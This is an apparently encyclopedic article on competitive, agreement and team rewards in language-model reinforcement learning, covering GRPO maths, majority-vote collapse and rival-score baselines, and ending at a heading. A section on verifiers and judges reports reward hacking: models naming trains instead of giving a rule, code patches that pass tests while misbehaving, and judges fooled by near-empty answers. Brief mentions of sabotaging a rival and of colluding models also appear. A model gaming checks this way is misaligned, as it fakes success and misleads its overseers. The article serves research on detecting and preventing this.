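# Competitive rewards in language-model training: paying a model to out-solve a rival

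## Training a language model with rewards, and where a rival comes in

A competitive reward is a training signal that depends on how a language model does relative to another model. Researchers can give a model extra credit for solving a mathematics problem that its rival failed to solve, for setting a problem that the rival cannot solve, for refuting the rival before a judge, or for winning a game. In standard reward training, a program or another model scores each answer on its own merits. Other methods do the opposite of competitive training and reward models for agreeing with each other or for a result they share. Most experiments with competitive rewards for language models date from 2025 and 2026, but they build on the much older fields of reinforcement learning and game theory.

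### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Two attempts at the same question therefore usually differ, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses that variation. In one training step, the model writes several attempts at a question, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score (its reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat the model as a "policy", the RL term for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which in this case are tokens.

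In a well-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model straight from pre-training, showed it no human-written solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, code and logic, with an additional reward for using the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each covering 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The share of problems the model solved with a single sampled attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students.

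The algorithm behind that run is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A raw score is hard to use on its own, because a correct answer to an easy question is much less of an achievement than a correct answer to one that the model nearly always gets wrong. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second network and uses the average reward of the group of attempts instead. The resulting number is the advantage of attempt $i$:

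$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero, up to rounding. Conventions for the standard deviation differ, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on GRPO's loss function, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard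 deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54. GRPO also caps the incentive to change an attempt's probability a lot in one update, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either drop the group or add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

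Often, a model's attempts at a question all succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups of attempts silent. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, this probability is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, but 66% for a question it solves one time in twenty. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the measured solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. At eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups were silent, and even at 64 attempts 17% were. Those figures describe one fixed model, so the share in a real run will change as the model improves.

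GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a rival's score can affect learning only if it makes some attempts get a higher reward than others.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions on which the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. For example, a lone correct attempt among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each correct attempt in an even split has an advantage of 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives less weight to questions with only a few correct attempts, which may be valuable to learn from. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the initially hardest quarter of questions to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. The simulation replaced the language model with one adjustable number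 per question, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about the size of the effect in practice.

### Verifiers, judges and reward hacking

The rewards come from two kinds of scorer, verifiers and judges. A verifier is a program that checks an answer mechanically, for example by comparing the final number with a reference answer or running code against unit tests. A judge is a language model that reads the attempt and decides whether it is right, or which of two sides has won.

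Verifiers are safer where they exist. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new task needs its own reference answer or test, and that open-ended work such as creative writing may have many good answers and no mechanical check. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models (networks that learn from comparisons or labels to output a score) for general requests. It avoided reward models on the reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen large-scale RL exploit them.

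Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) showed models a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that separates the two, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only that the answer gave every listed train the right label. Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

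To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same submission again, so that only a real rule would pass, not a list of names. They then trained two copies of one model, identical except for the verifier. In the copy trained with the original check, the gap between its scores on the original and renamed checks kept growing. The copy trained with the renamed check showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that the loophole in the verifier caused the behaviour, though it comes from a single family of logic puzzles.

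Such loopholes also appear in ordinary training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers 873 coding runs from a set that developers had used to fine-tune a model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the true fix on a case described in the bug report.

Judges can fail in cruder ways. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated a training run that had collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution", and the judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. On one benchmark, it accepted such empty responses about half the time. The weakness depends heavily on the judge, since OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on average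 on the same benchmark.

A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges to score medical and science answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the scores from a stronger panel of judges improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel's majority 92% of the time, reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met. Adding a rival doesn't fix this by itself, because if a judge picks the winner, a model can win by persuading the judge of something false.

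### Five ways to reward two models

When two models are being trained, the designer has to decide how each model's result affects its own reward and the other's. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and models A and B each answer either 12 or 15. In each cell below, the first number is A's reward and the second is B's.

| A answers | B answers | Own answer only | Team reward | Agreement reward |
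|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 12 | 15 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each model's reward depends only on its own answer, A's reward would be the same without B. A team reward gives both models one score for their joint result, which in this table is 1 if at least one of them solves the problem. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, call this a common-payoff game, in which the players have no conflicting interests and only need to coordinate.

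An agreement reward gives both models a point whenever their answers match. It needs no reference answer, which makes it attractive where no verifier exists (majority voting over many attempts uses a similar idea). But it also rewards two models for making the same mistake.

The next two schemes are contests.

| A answers | B answers | Constant-sum contest | Sum | Contest with a bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
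| 12 | 12 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 15 | 1, −1 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 15 | 12 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In a constant-sum game, the two players' rewards add up to the same number in every outcome, so one player gains only what the other loses. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. Any constant-sum game can be made zero-sum by subtracting a fixed amount from all of one player's rewards, which leaves that player's preferences unchanged. Shoham and Leyton-Brown add that the idea is useful mainly for two players, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a dummy third player whose reward cancels the total of the other two.

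The second contest gives a model 2 for a right answer, plus a conversion bonus of 1 if its rival got the problem wrong. It is competitive, since A does better when B fails, but it isn't constant-sum, because the models earn a total of 4 when both are right and nothing when both are wrong. The payoffs of 0, 2 and 3 come from *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026), where only the model that answers second can earn the bonus. In the table, either model can earn it, which keeps the game symmetric.

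The two contests differ most when A is wrong. In the constant-sum contest, B's failure still raises A's reward from −1 to 0, so a model can gain from a rival's failure without solving anything. With the conversion bonus, A gets 0 whatever B does. When A is right, B's failure earns A one extra point in both contests, so both give a model some reason to make its rival worse.

### Nash equilibrium and self-play

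The usual tool for working out where such incentives lead is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Earlier theory had mostly dealt with two-player zero-sum games, and *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium for a much wider class.

Of the five schemes above, the own-answer reward and the two contests each have just one equilibrium, in which both models answer 12. The agreement reward has a second, in which both make the same mistake and answer 15, because a model that corrects itself alone drops from 1 to 0. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate the same structure with two drivers on a road without traffic rules, who do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. Under the team reward, if A is right, B gets full reward even for a wrong answer and has nothing to gain by improving.

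(This is an idealization. A model can't simply choose to be right, and training only shifts probabilities a little at a time. The equilibria are still a useful guide to where a reward stops pushing.)

In some games, every equilibrium requires the players to choose at random. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Any predictable choice loses to an opponent who notices it, so in equilibrium each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability.

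Self-play means training a model against itself, an earlier version of itself, or a copy in another role. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by playing itself in the 1950s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached a very high level at backgammon the same way in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. The opponent improves with the learner, so the two stay about equally strong. Self-play also suits board games because, in a two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against any opponent. Outside such games an equilibrium gives no such guarantee, and most of what people want from language models is not a zero-sum game.

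Designers have made a language model's reward depend on a rival in four ways. Two models can attempt the same problem, with extra reward for solving it when the other fails. One model can set problems for another and earn reward when they are hard for the solver but still possible. Two models can play each other at a game with fixed rules, and the result sets both rewards. Or one model can act as a critic or an attacker, earning reward for exposing another model's mistakes (as in debate before a judge) or for provoking it into unsafe behaviour.

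## Rewarding agreement between answers or between models

The two main alternatives to competition are agreement rewards and team rewards. A model can earn an agreement reward by matching another model's answers, as in the earlier table, or by giving the same answer across repeated attempts.

### Majority vote as a reward

In the most common kind of agreement reward, a model answers a question several times, and the training program treats the most frequent final answer as if it were correct. If $C(a)$ is the number of attempts that end in answer $a$, then attempt $i$, with answer $a_i$, receives

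$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \arg\max_a C(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula uses no reference answer, so the program only needs to extract a final answer from each attempt and tell whether two answers are the same. A model can therefore train on any collection of unlabelled questions, including those on a test it is about to take. A method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains on test questions in this way.

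Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 15 five times, 12 twice and 9 once. With a verifier, each correct attempt would get an advantage of +1.73. Under majority vote, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each attempt that answered 15 gets +0.77 and each correct attempt gets −1.29. The update pushes the model away from the right answer. If the five matching attempts had been correct, the update would have pushed the model toward the right answer.

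Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, turned this into a proposition that they named "Model Collapse": training on majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer $y^*$ towards 1, whether or not $y^*$ is true. The proof assumes that $y^*$ wins the vote, so every other answer earns nothing. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the log-probability of $y^*$ by approximately

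$$\Delta \log \pi(y^*) \approx \eta \, \pi(y^*) \, \lVert \nabla \log \pi(y^*) \rVert^2$$

This can't be negative, so the log-probability keeps rising, and it can't rise above 0. (A rising sequence with a ceiling must settle somewhere, but not necessarily at the ceiling, and the published proof skips this step. The conclusion still holds for the simplified model in the proof, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. There the gradient vanishes only when $y^*$ has probability 1.)

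In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reached the same result for training that penalizes drift from a reference model. In the limit, the model always gives its original majority answer, though it can still reach that answer by different lines of reasoning. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, fully optimizing against one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a model that gives an answer 60% of the time would then give it about 80% of the time. Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so the increase is smaller. Their theorem also assumes that the winning answer never changes during training, which they found to hold when the model samples enough attempts.

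Both results treat each question in isolation. A real model answers every question with the same parameters, so what it learns on one question changes its behaviour on others. This can make majority vote much worse or much better than the theory implies.

### Collapse in practice

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,024 physics, chemistry and biology questions. They kept only questions that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training. The reward was based on a vote among 16 attempts at each question. Performance rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

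By step 846 the model was answering 0 regardless of the question. One of the two published examples asks how to prepare a sucrose solution. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both attempts received the full reward of 1.0 because all the attempts agreed. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had described this failure as a hypothetical, using the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

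Once all the attempts agree, the vote no longer pushes the model to change. The collapse also goes beyond what the two proofs predict. They imply that the model settles on the answer it already gives most often to each question, which for the sucrose problem was presumably not 0. A likely explanation is that answering 0 wins the vote on many questions, and training on those makes the model answer 0 on the others too, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

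Only one of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested improved when trained with a majority-vote reward. That model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had extra mathematical pre-training, and it improved on both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with majority vote matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept climbing while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts, and performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices only postponed the collapse to about step 1,000.

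### When wrong votes still help

The case against majority vote would be simple if a wrong vote always did harm, but two studies from 2026 found otherwise.

He et al. selected 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer over 64 attempts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems, using the majority vote as the label. The labels were all wrong except for one or two at each of a few early steps, and none was right after step 100. The model's scores on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 benchmarks still improved, and it did not collapse.

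A smaller test used single problems for training, with the model's own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. After training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model still solved two unseen problems it had previously got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also learned to solve both of those problems when it trained on them directly, so they were probably easy for it to learn.

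Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the updates from many questions, and each question's own update accounts for under 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore matters only if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. For $B$ update vectors of typical length $s$ and average alignment $\bar\rho$ (0 if their directions are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the length of the sum is

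$$s\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho)}$$

Without alignment, 256 vectors add up to only 16 times the length of one. Updates from correct labels are weakly aligned. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right, so 256 of these updates add up to about 41 times the length of one. The errors from wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned, about the same as for a random reward. The correct signal therefore grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger, and starts to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions.

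One test of the idea compared the direction of the majority-vote update with that of the answer-key update on five models. Two answer-key updates from different halves of a batch have a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model, so that is the fair benchmark. Majority vote came close to it on all five models (0.834 against 0.842 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for example), and after a correction for sampling noise the two directions were indistinguishable. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update was still expected to raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them.

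The most convincing part is a control that holds the number of errors fixed. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left the corrected cosine with the true update at 1.01. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect attempts, reduced it to 0.29. At 31% it was negative, so the model would have moved the wrong way. The effect therefore depends on whether the errors have something in common, which also fits the collapse to 0.

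However, the measured similarity leaves out questions where the answer key gives no training signal because the attempts are all right or all wrong. If all are right, they agree, so the vote gives no signal either. If all are wrong but differ, the vote still pushes the model towards one of the wrong answers.

Wilson and colleagues also ran the training itself, on Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 questions per step. On the 500 held-out problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, after 20 steps:

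| Gain over the untrained model, in percentage points | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved by a single attempt | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Share of problems where the majority of 64 attempts is right | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Majority vote produced most of the improvement on single attempts but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. The model mostly learned to be more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. It also learned something new, because of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the base model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance.

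These runs are short and cover one model, with two runs per reward. The errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance over the nine steps in which Wilson and colleagues tracked them. He and colleagues also saw majority vote keep pace with the answer key early on, so the two studies differ mostly in emphasis. The batch sizes also differ. Some of He and colleagues' runs used 32 questions per step, which may be too few for wrong votes to cancel out, though neither group tested that explanation. Wilson and colleagues add that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain from wrong votes may not come from the votes.

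The studies conflict on repetition. Wilson et al. expect errors to build up when a model revisits the same questions, and recommend fresh and varied ones. He et al. found that training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems, repeated over 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. The votes on the 32 problems also soon became unanimous, which may be a simpler explanation, since little was left to push the model off course.

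### Defences against a wrong majority

One defence is to look at how an attempt reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues split each attempt into steps and, after each step, compared the probability the model gave to that attempt's final answer with the probabilities it gave to the answers from other attempts. In correct attempts, the final answer tended to become the most probable early and remain so. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a correct attempt's final answer was the most probable at 82% of the steps on average, against 24% for an incorrect attempt. Their method, CoVo, rewards answers whose attempts show this pattern and adds a bonus for exploring less likely reasoning.

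Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 68.2% of MATH-500 when trained with CoVo, against 67.8% with majority vote and 67.4% with GRPO using the answer key. CoVo's lead over majority vote is two problems out of 500. The better evidence for CoVo is that its rewards stayed accurate for longer during training. The reward signal still comes entirely from the model, so an error that the model commits to early and confidently can also look steady.

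*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) picks an answer by combining two votes. The model first answers as usual. A temporary copy then takes one training step that lowers the probability of whatever it was most confident about, and answers again. An answer with a share $p_0$ of the first vote and $p_1$ of the second scores $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, and the method picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 60% to 10% while the right one stays at 30%. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right one 0.30, so the method picks the right answer even though it had a smaller share of the first vote.

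They trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged the pass@1 scores over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Dual Consensus | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

Llama benefits most, and plain majority vote barely helped it. On the two Qwen models the gain is a point or less. The averages are over 16 sampled answers per question, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Neither vote would correct an error that the model makes consistently enough.

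Preparing the model beforehand may help more than changing the vote. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full worked reasoning or with final solutions only. Under majority vote, only the version trained on full reasoning improved substantially, and pre-training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain. They link this to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Stopping early is a precaution that takes less compute. In tests on seven models, He and colleagues found that the longer a model lasted under majority vote before collapsing, the more it gained from ordinary training with the answer key.

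### Rewarding several models as a team

Agreement can also come from different models. In RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, several models each answer a question many times, and a model's votes count for more if its own answers are consistent. Combining models brings in knowledge that one model may lack, but a model that is consistently wrong also gets more weight.

A team reward, which doesn't require the models to agree, can weaken each model's incentive to learn, especially when its partner is strong. Under the rule in the previous section, a model gains nothing from a right answer when its partner is already right. If the partner is right with probability $q$, being right raises the model's reward by only $1-q$ on average, or 0.1 with a partner that solves 90% of the problems.

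In MAPoRL, a training method from Park, Han and colleagues (2025), several models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns, rather than only pooling their answers. A verifier scores the answers and the discussion, with extra reward for helpful corrections and persuasion, and all the models train together on those scores.

Their two-agent analysis asks when a model gains by collaborating, given how often its partner does. Some invented numbers show why the partner's behaviour matters. Suppose a model earns 0.6 by working alone, 0.9 if both models collaborate, and 0.4 if it tries to collaborate with a partner that ignores it. If the partner collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating is better when

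$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) > 0.6$$

which means $p > 0.4$. Below that, the model does better alone. Both models collaborating is a Nash equilibrium, but so is neither collaborating. Training one model with a fixed partner that rarely collaborates would therefore teach it to work alone. Park and colleagues found that training models individually was not enough to produce effective collaboration, while training them together improved their joint results, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. In the invented example, training both together would not be enough by itself if both began below the threshold, which is a reason to reward useful discussion directly.

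Work on a method called Compositional RL found that training a model to answer correctly on its own can make it a worse collaborator. One plausible reason is that rewarding a model for its own final answer gives it no incentive to give a partner a usable explanation or catch the partner's mistakes. Beliaev's Agon experiment, covered below, includes a cooperative arm alongside the competitive one.

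### What agreement can reveal

Agreement between two models is better evidence that an answer is correct when their mistakes are independent and spread over many wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. They are both right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.9%, so when they agree they are right about 98% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, they are both wrong in the same way 9% of the time, so when they agree they are right only about 84% of the time. If the two models make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right 70% of the time, so their agreement adds no information.

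Models that share training data or a common ancestor are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and several attempts from one model are likely to share even more. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail on widely held misconceptions for this reason. Adding attempts doesn't help, because more votes only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. Two models can also agree because each approves the other's work without checking it, a form of collusion discussed later.

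Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two attempts differ, at least one of them is wrong. But majority vote treats the most common answer as correct and penalizes the others, and the most common answer may be wrong.

Agreement rewards suit tasks where a program can compare short answers, there are many different ways to be wrong, and the model already gets most answers right. Mathematics with numerical answers fits well, and most of the successes come from it. Open-ended work such as essays and advice fits badly, since two good answers may have nothing in common. He and colleagues also consider it safe to use agreement rewards to adapt a model to a small test set. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base on those problems and on AIME 2024, with no collapse.

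## How a rival's score changes the training signal, and when it cancels out

The most obvious competitive reward is the model's own score minus its rival's. Its values can be quite different from those of an ordinary reward, but on average it trains the model the same way. A bonus for solving what the rival failed to solve does change training, though possibly for reasons that have little to do with competition.

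Below, $c(b)$ is 1 if the model's answer $b$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c(a)$ scores the rival's answer $a$ the same way. The main example is Beliaev's Agon, in which the rival writes several draft solutions to each problem. The model then makes one attempt per draft, after reading a summary of the draft that leaves out its final answer.

### Subtracting the rival's score

In the simplest form of RL, each attempt moves the parameters in the direction that makes that attempt more probable, written $\nabla \log \pi(b)$, by an amount proportional to its reward. Averaged over everything the model might write, these directions cancel:

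$$\sum_b \pi(b)\,\nabla \log \pi(b) = \sum_b \nabla \pi(b) = \nabla \sum_b \pi(b) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so when an update changes them, the changes add up to zero. If part of the reward is the same whatever the model writes, it multiplies that zero and cancels out on average. RL researchers call such a term a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a baseline changes how noisy the updates are but shouldn't change what the model learns to do.

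Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 12, with probability 0.4 and the wrong answer, 15, with probability 0.6, and one parameter controls the split. Each unit of reward pushes the parameter up by 0.6 when the model answers 12 and down by 0.4 when it answers 15. If 12 earns 1 and 15 earns 0, the average push is $0.4 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. If we subtract the score of a rival that answered correctly, 12 earns 0 and 15 earns −1, so the average push is $0.6 \times (-1) \times (-0.4) = 0.24$, the same as before.

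The rival's score counts as a baseline because the model's answer can't change it. The reward $c(b) - c(a)$ is also the constant-sum contest from the earlier table, so that contest trains a model in the same average direction as rewarding it only for its own answer. The model gets a higher reward when its rival fails, but this doesn't reinforce any particular behaviour on average, because nothing the model wrote caused the failure. This no longer holds if the model can influence the rival, for example by writing a misleading draft, a form of sabotage covered later. In Agon, the drafting model's reward contains no rival term.

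Any reward that depends only on whether each of the two models is right splits into a baseline and a gap. The gap is how much higher the model's reward is for a right answer than for a wrong one, given the rival's result. Only the gap affects the average update.

| Reward | Gap when the rival is right | Gap when the rival is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correctness, $2c(b)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Margin, $3c(b) - c(a)$ | 3 | 3 |
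| Conversion bonus, $2c(b) + c(b)(1 - c(a))$ | 2 | 3 |

The margin reward, $2c(b) + (c(b) - c(a))$, only makes every gap between rewards 1.5 times as large as it would be with $2c(b)$ alone, and GRPO removes that factor too when it divides by the standard deviation. In Beliaev's single training runs, the model scored 49% with the margin reward, 46% with no rival term, and 61% with the conversion bonus.

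The cancellation is exact only in the simplest form of RL. GRPO disturbs it slightly by dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the model's answers. Training systems also often generate attempts with one copy of the model and update another, correcting for the mismatch by weighting each attempt by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies. They usually cap that ratio so that a few attempts can't dominate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that with a cap, the average push is no longer exactly zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the update. Subtracting the group mean fixes this when one ratio covers the whole answer, but generally leaves a bias when each token has its own ratio, as in GRPO. The two copies are usually close, so the effect is probably small.

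### A rival shared by the whole group

Suppose that all the attempts in a group face the same rival answer, and that the reward includes the conversion bonus. A correct attempt then earns 2 if the rival was right and 3 if it was wrong. With two correct attempts out of four, the rewards are either 2, 0, 2, 0 or 3, 0, 3, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 1 in the first case and both 1.5 in the second. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1 in both cases, so the rival's result doesn't affect them.

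More generally, if every reward in a group has the form $k\,c(b_i) + m$ with the same $k > 0$ and $m$, subtracting the mean removes $m$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $k$. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so it would keep $k$. With a shared rival, problems that the rival failed would then get 1.5 times as much weight, but the rival still wouldn't change which attempts the model learns from within each problem.

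The cancellation also requires that nothing else in the reward varies within the group. Agon adds 0.5 for a well-formed answer. Suppose that the first and third of four attempts are correct and that only the third is badly formatted. If the shared rival was right, the rewards are 2.5, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.26, −0.98, +0.70 and −0.98. If the rival was wrong, the advantages are +1.17, −0.99, +0.81 and −0.99. The format bonus matters less when a correct answer earns 3 than when it earns 2, so the rival's result still has a small effect, but only on how much formatting counts. If all four attempts have the same format, the cancellation is exact.

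### Why the conversion bonus survives

The conversion bonus $c(b)(1 - c(a))$ multiplies the rival's score by something the model controls. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains why this matters in general. A term that depends on the model's output can't be moved outside the sum over outputs, so its average effect need not be zero.

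Take four pairs that cover every combination of results, and leave out the format term. Each cell shows the reward and then the advantage.

| Rival $c(a)$ | Model $c(b)$ | Plain correctness | Conversion bonus | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 → +1.00 | 2 → +0.58 | 2 → +0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.96 | −1 → −1.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 → +1.00 | 3 → +1.35 | 3 → +1.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.96 | 0 → −0.63 |

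With the bonus, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. Solving a problem after a failed draft now earns more than twice the advantage of solving it after a correct one.

The margin reward's advantages also look competitive. It gives twice as much credit for a right answer when the rival failed, and twice as much blame for a wrong answer when the rival succeeded. But the difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1.90 either way. Compared with an even split, the margin reward lowers both advantages after a correct draft (the top two rows) by 0.32 and raises both after a failed draft (the bottom two) by the same amount. In any single group, these shifts push the model away from whatever it wrote after a correct draft. Over many groups the pushes cancel, because the shift is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. With the bonus, the difference between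 a right and a wrong answer is 1.54 after a correct draft and 2.31 after a failed one, so the rival's effect doesn't average out.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model answers correctly after reading draft $a$. Before normalization, the average update under the conversion bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[(3 - c(a))\,\nabla p(a)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\nabla p(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[(1 - c(a))\,\nabla p(a)\big]$$

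The first term on the right is ordinary training. The second pushes the model to be right specifically after a failed draft.

If the model couldn't see the drafts, $p$ would be the same for all of them. The bonus would multiply each problem's update by $3 - q$, where $q$ is the rival's success rate, without changing the update's direction. Beliaev says the proper test of competition without information exchange is to give each attempt a different hidden draft, and leaves this for future work. By the formula, such a test would show little gain under GRPO, so for the bonus to help much, drafts must differ within the group and the model must be able to see them.

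The bonus does nothing when all the model's attempts are wrong, since they all earn 0. If all four are right and two of the drafts failed, the rewards are 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rewarding correctness alone would produce no update from this group, but the bonus produces a full-sized one that discourages two correct answers. For a problem that the model always solves, these updates are only noise.

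### Competition, or more weight on hard cases?

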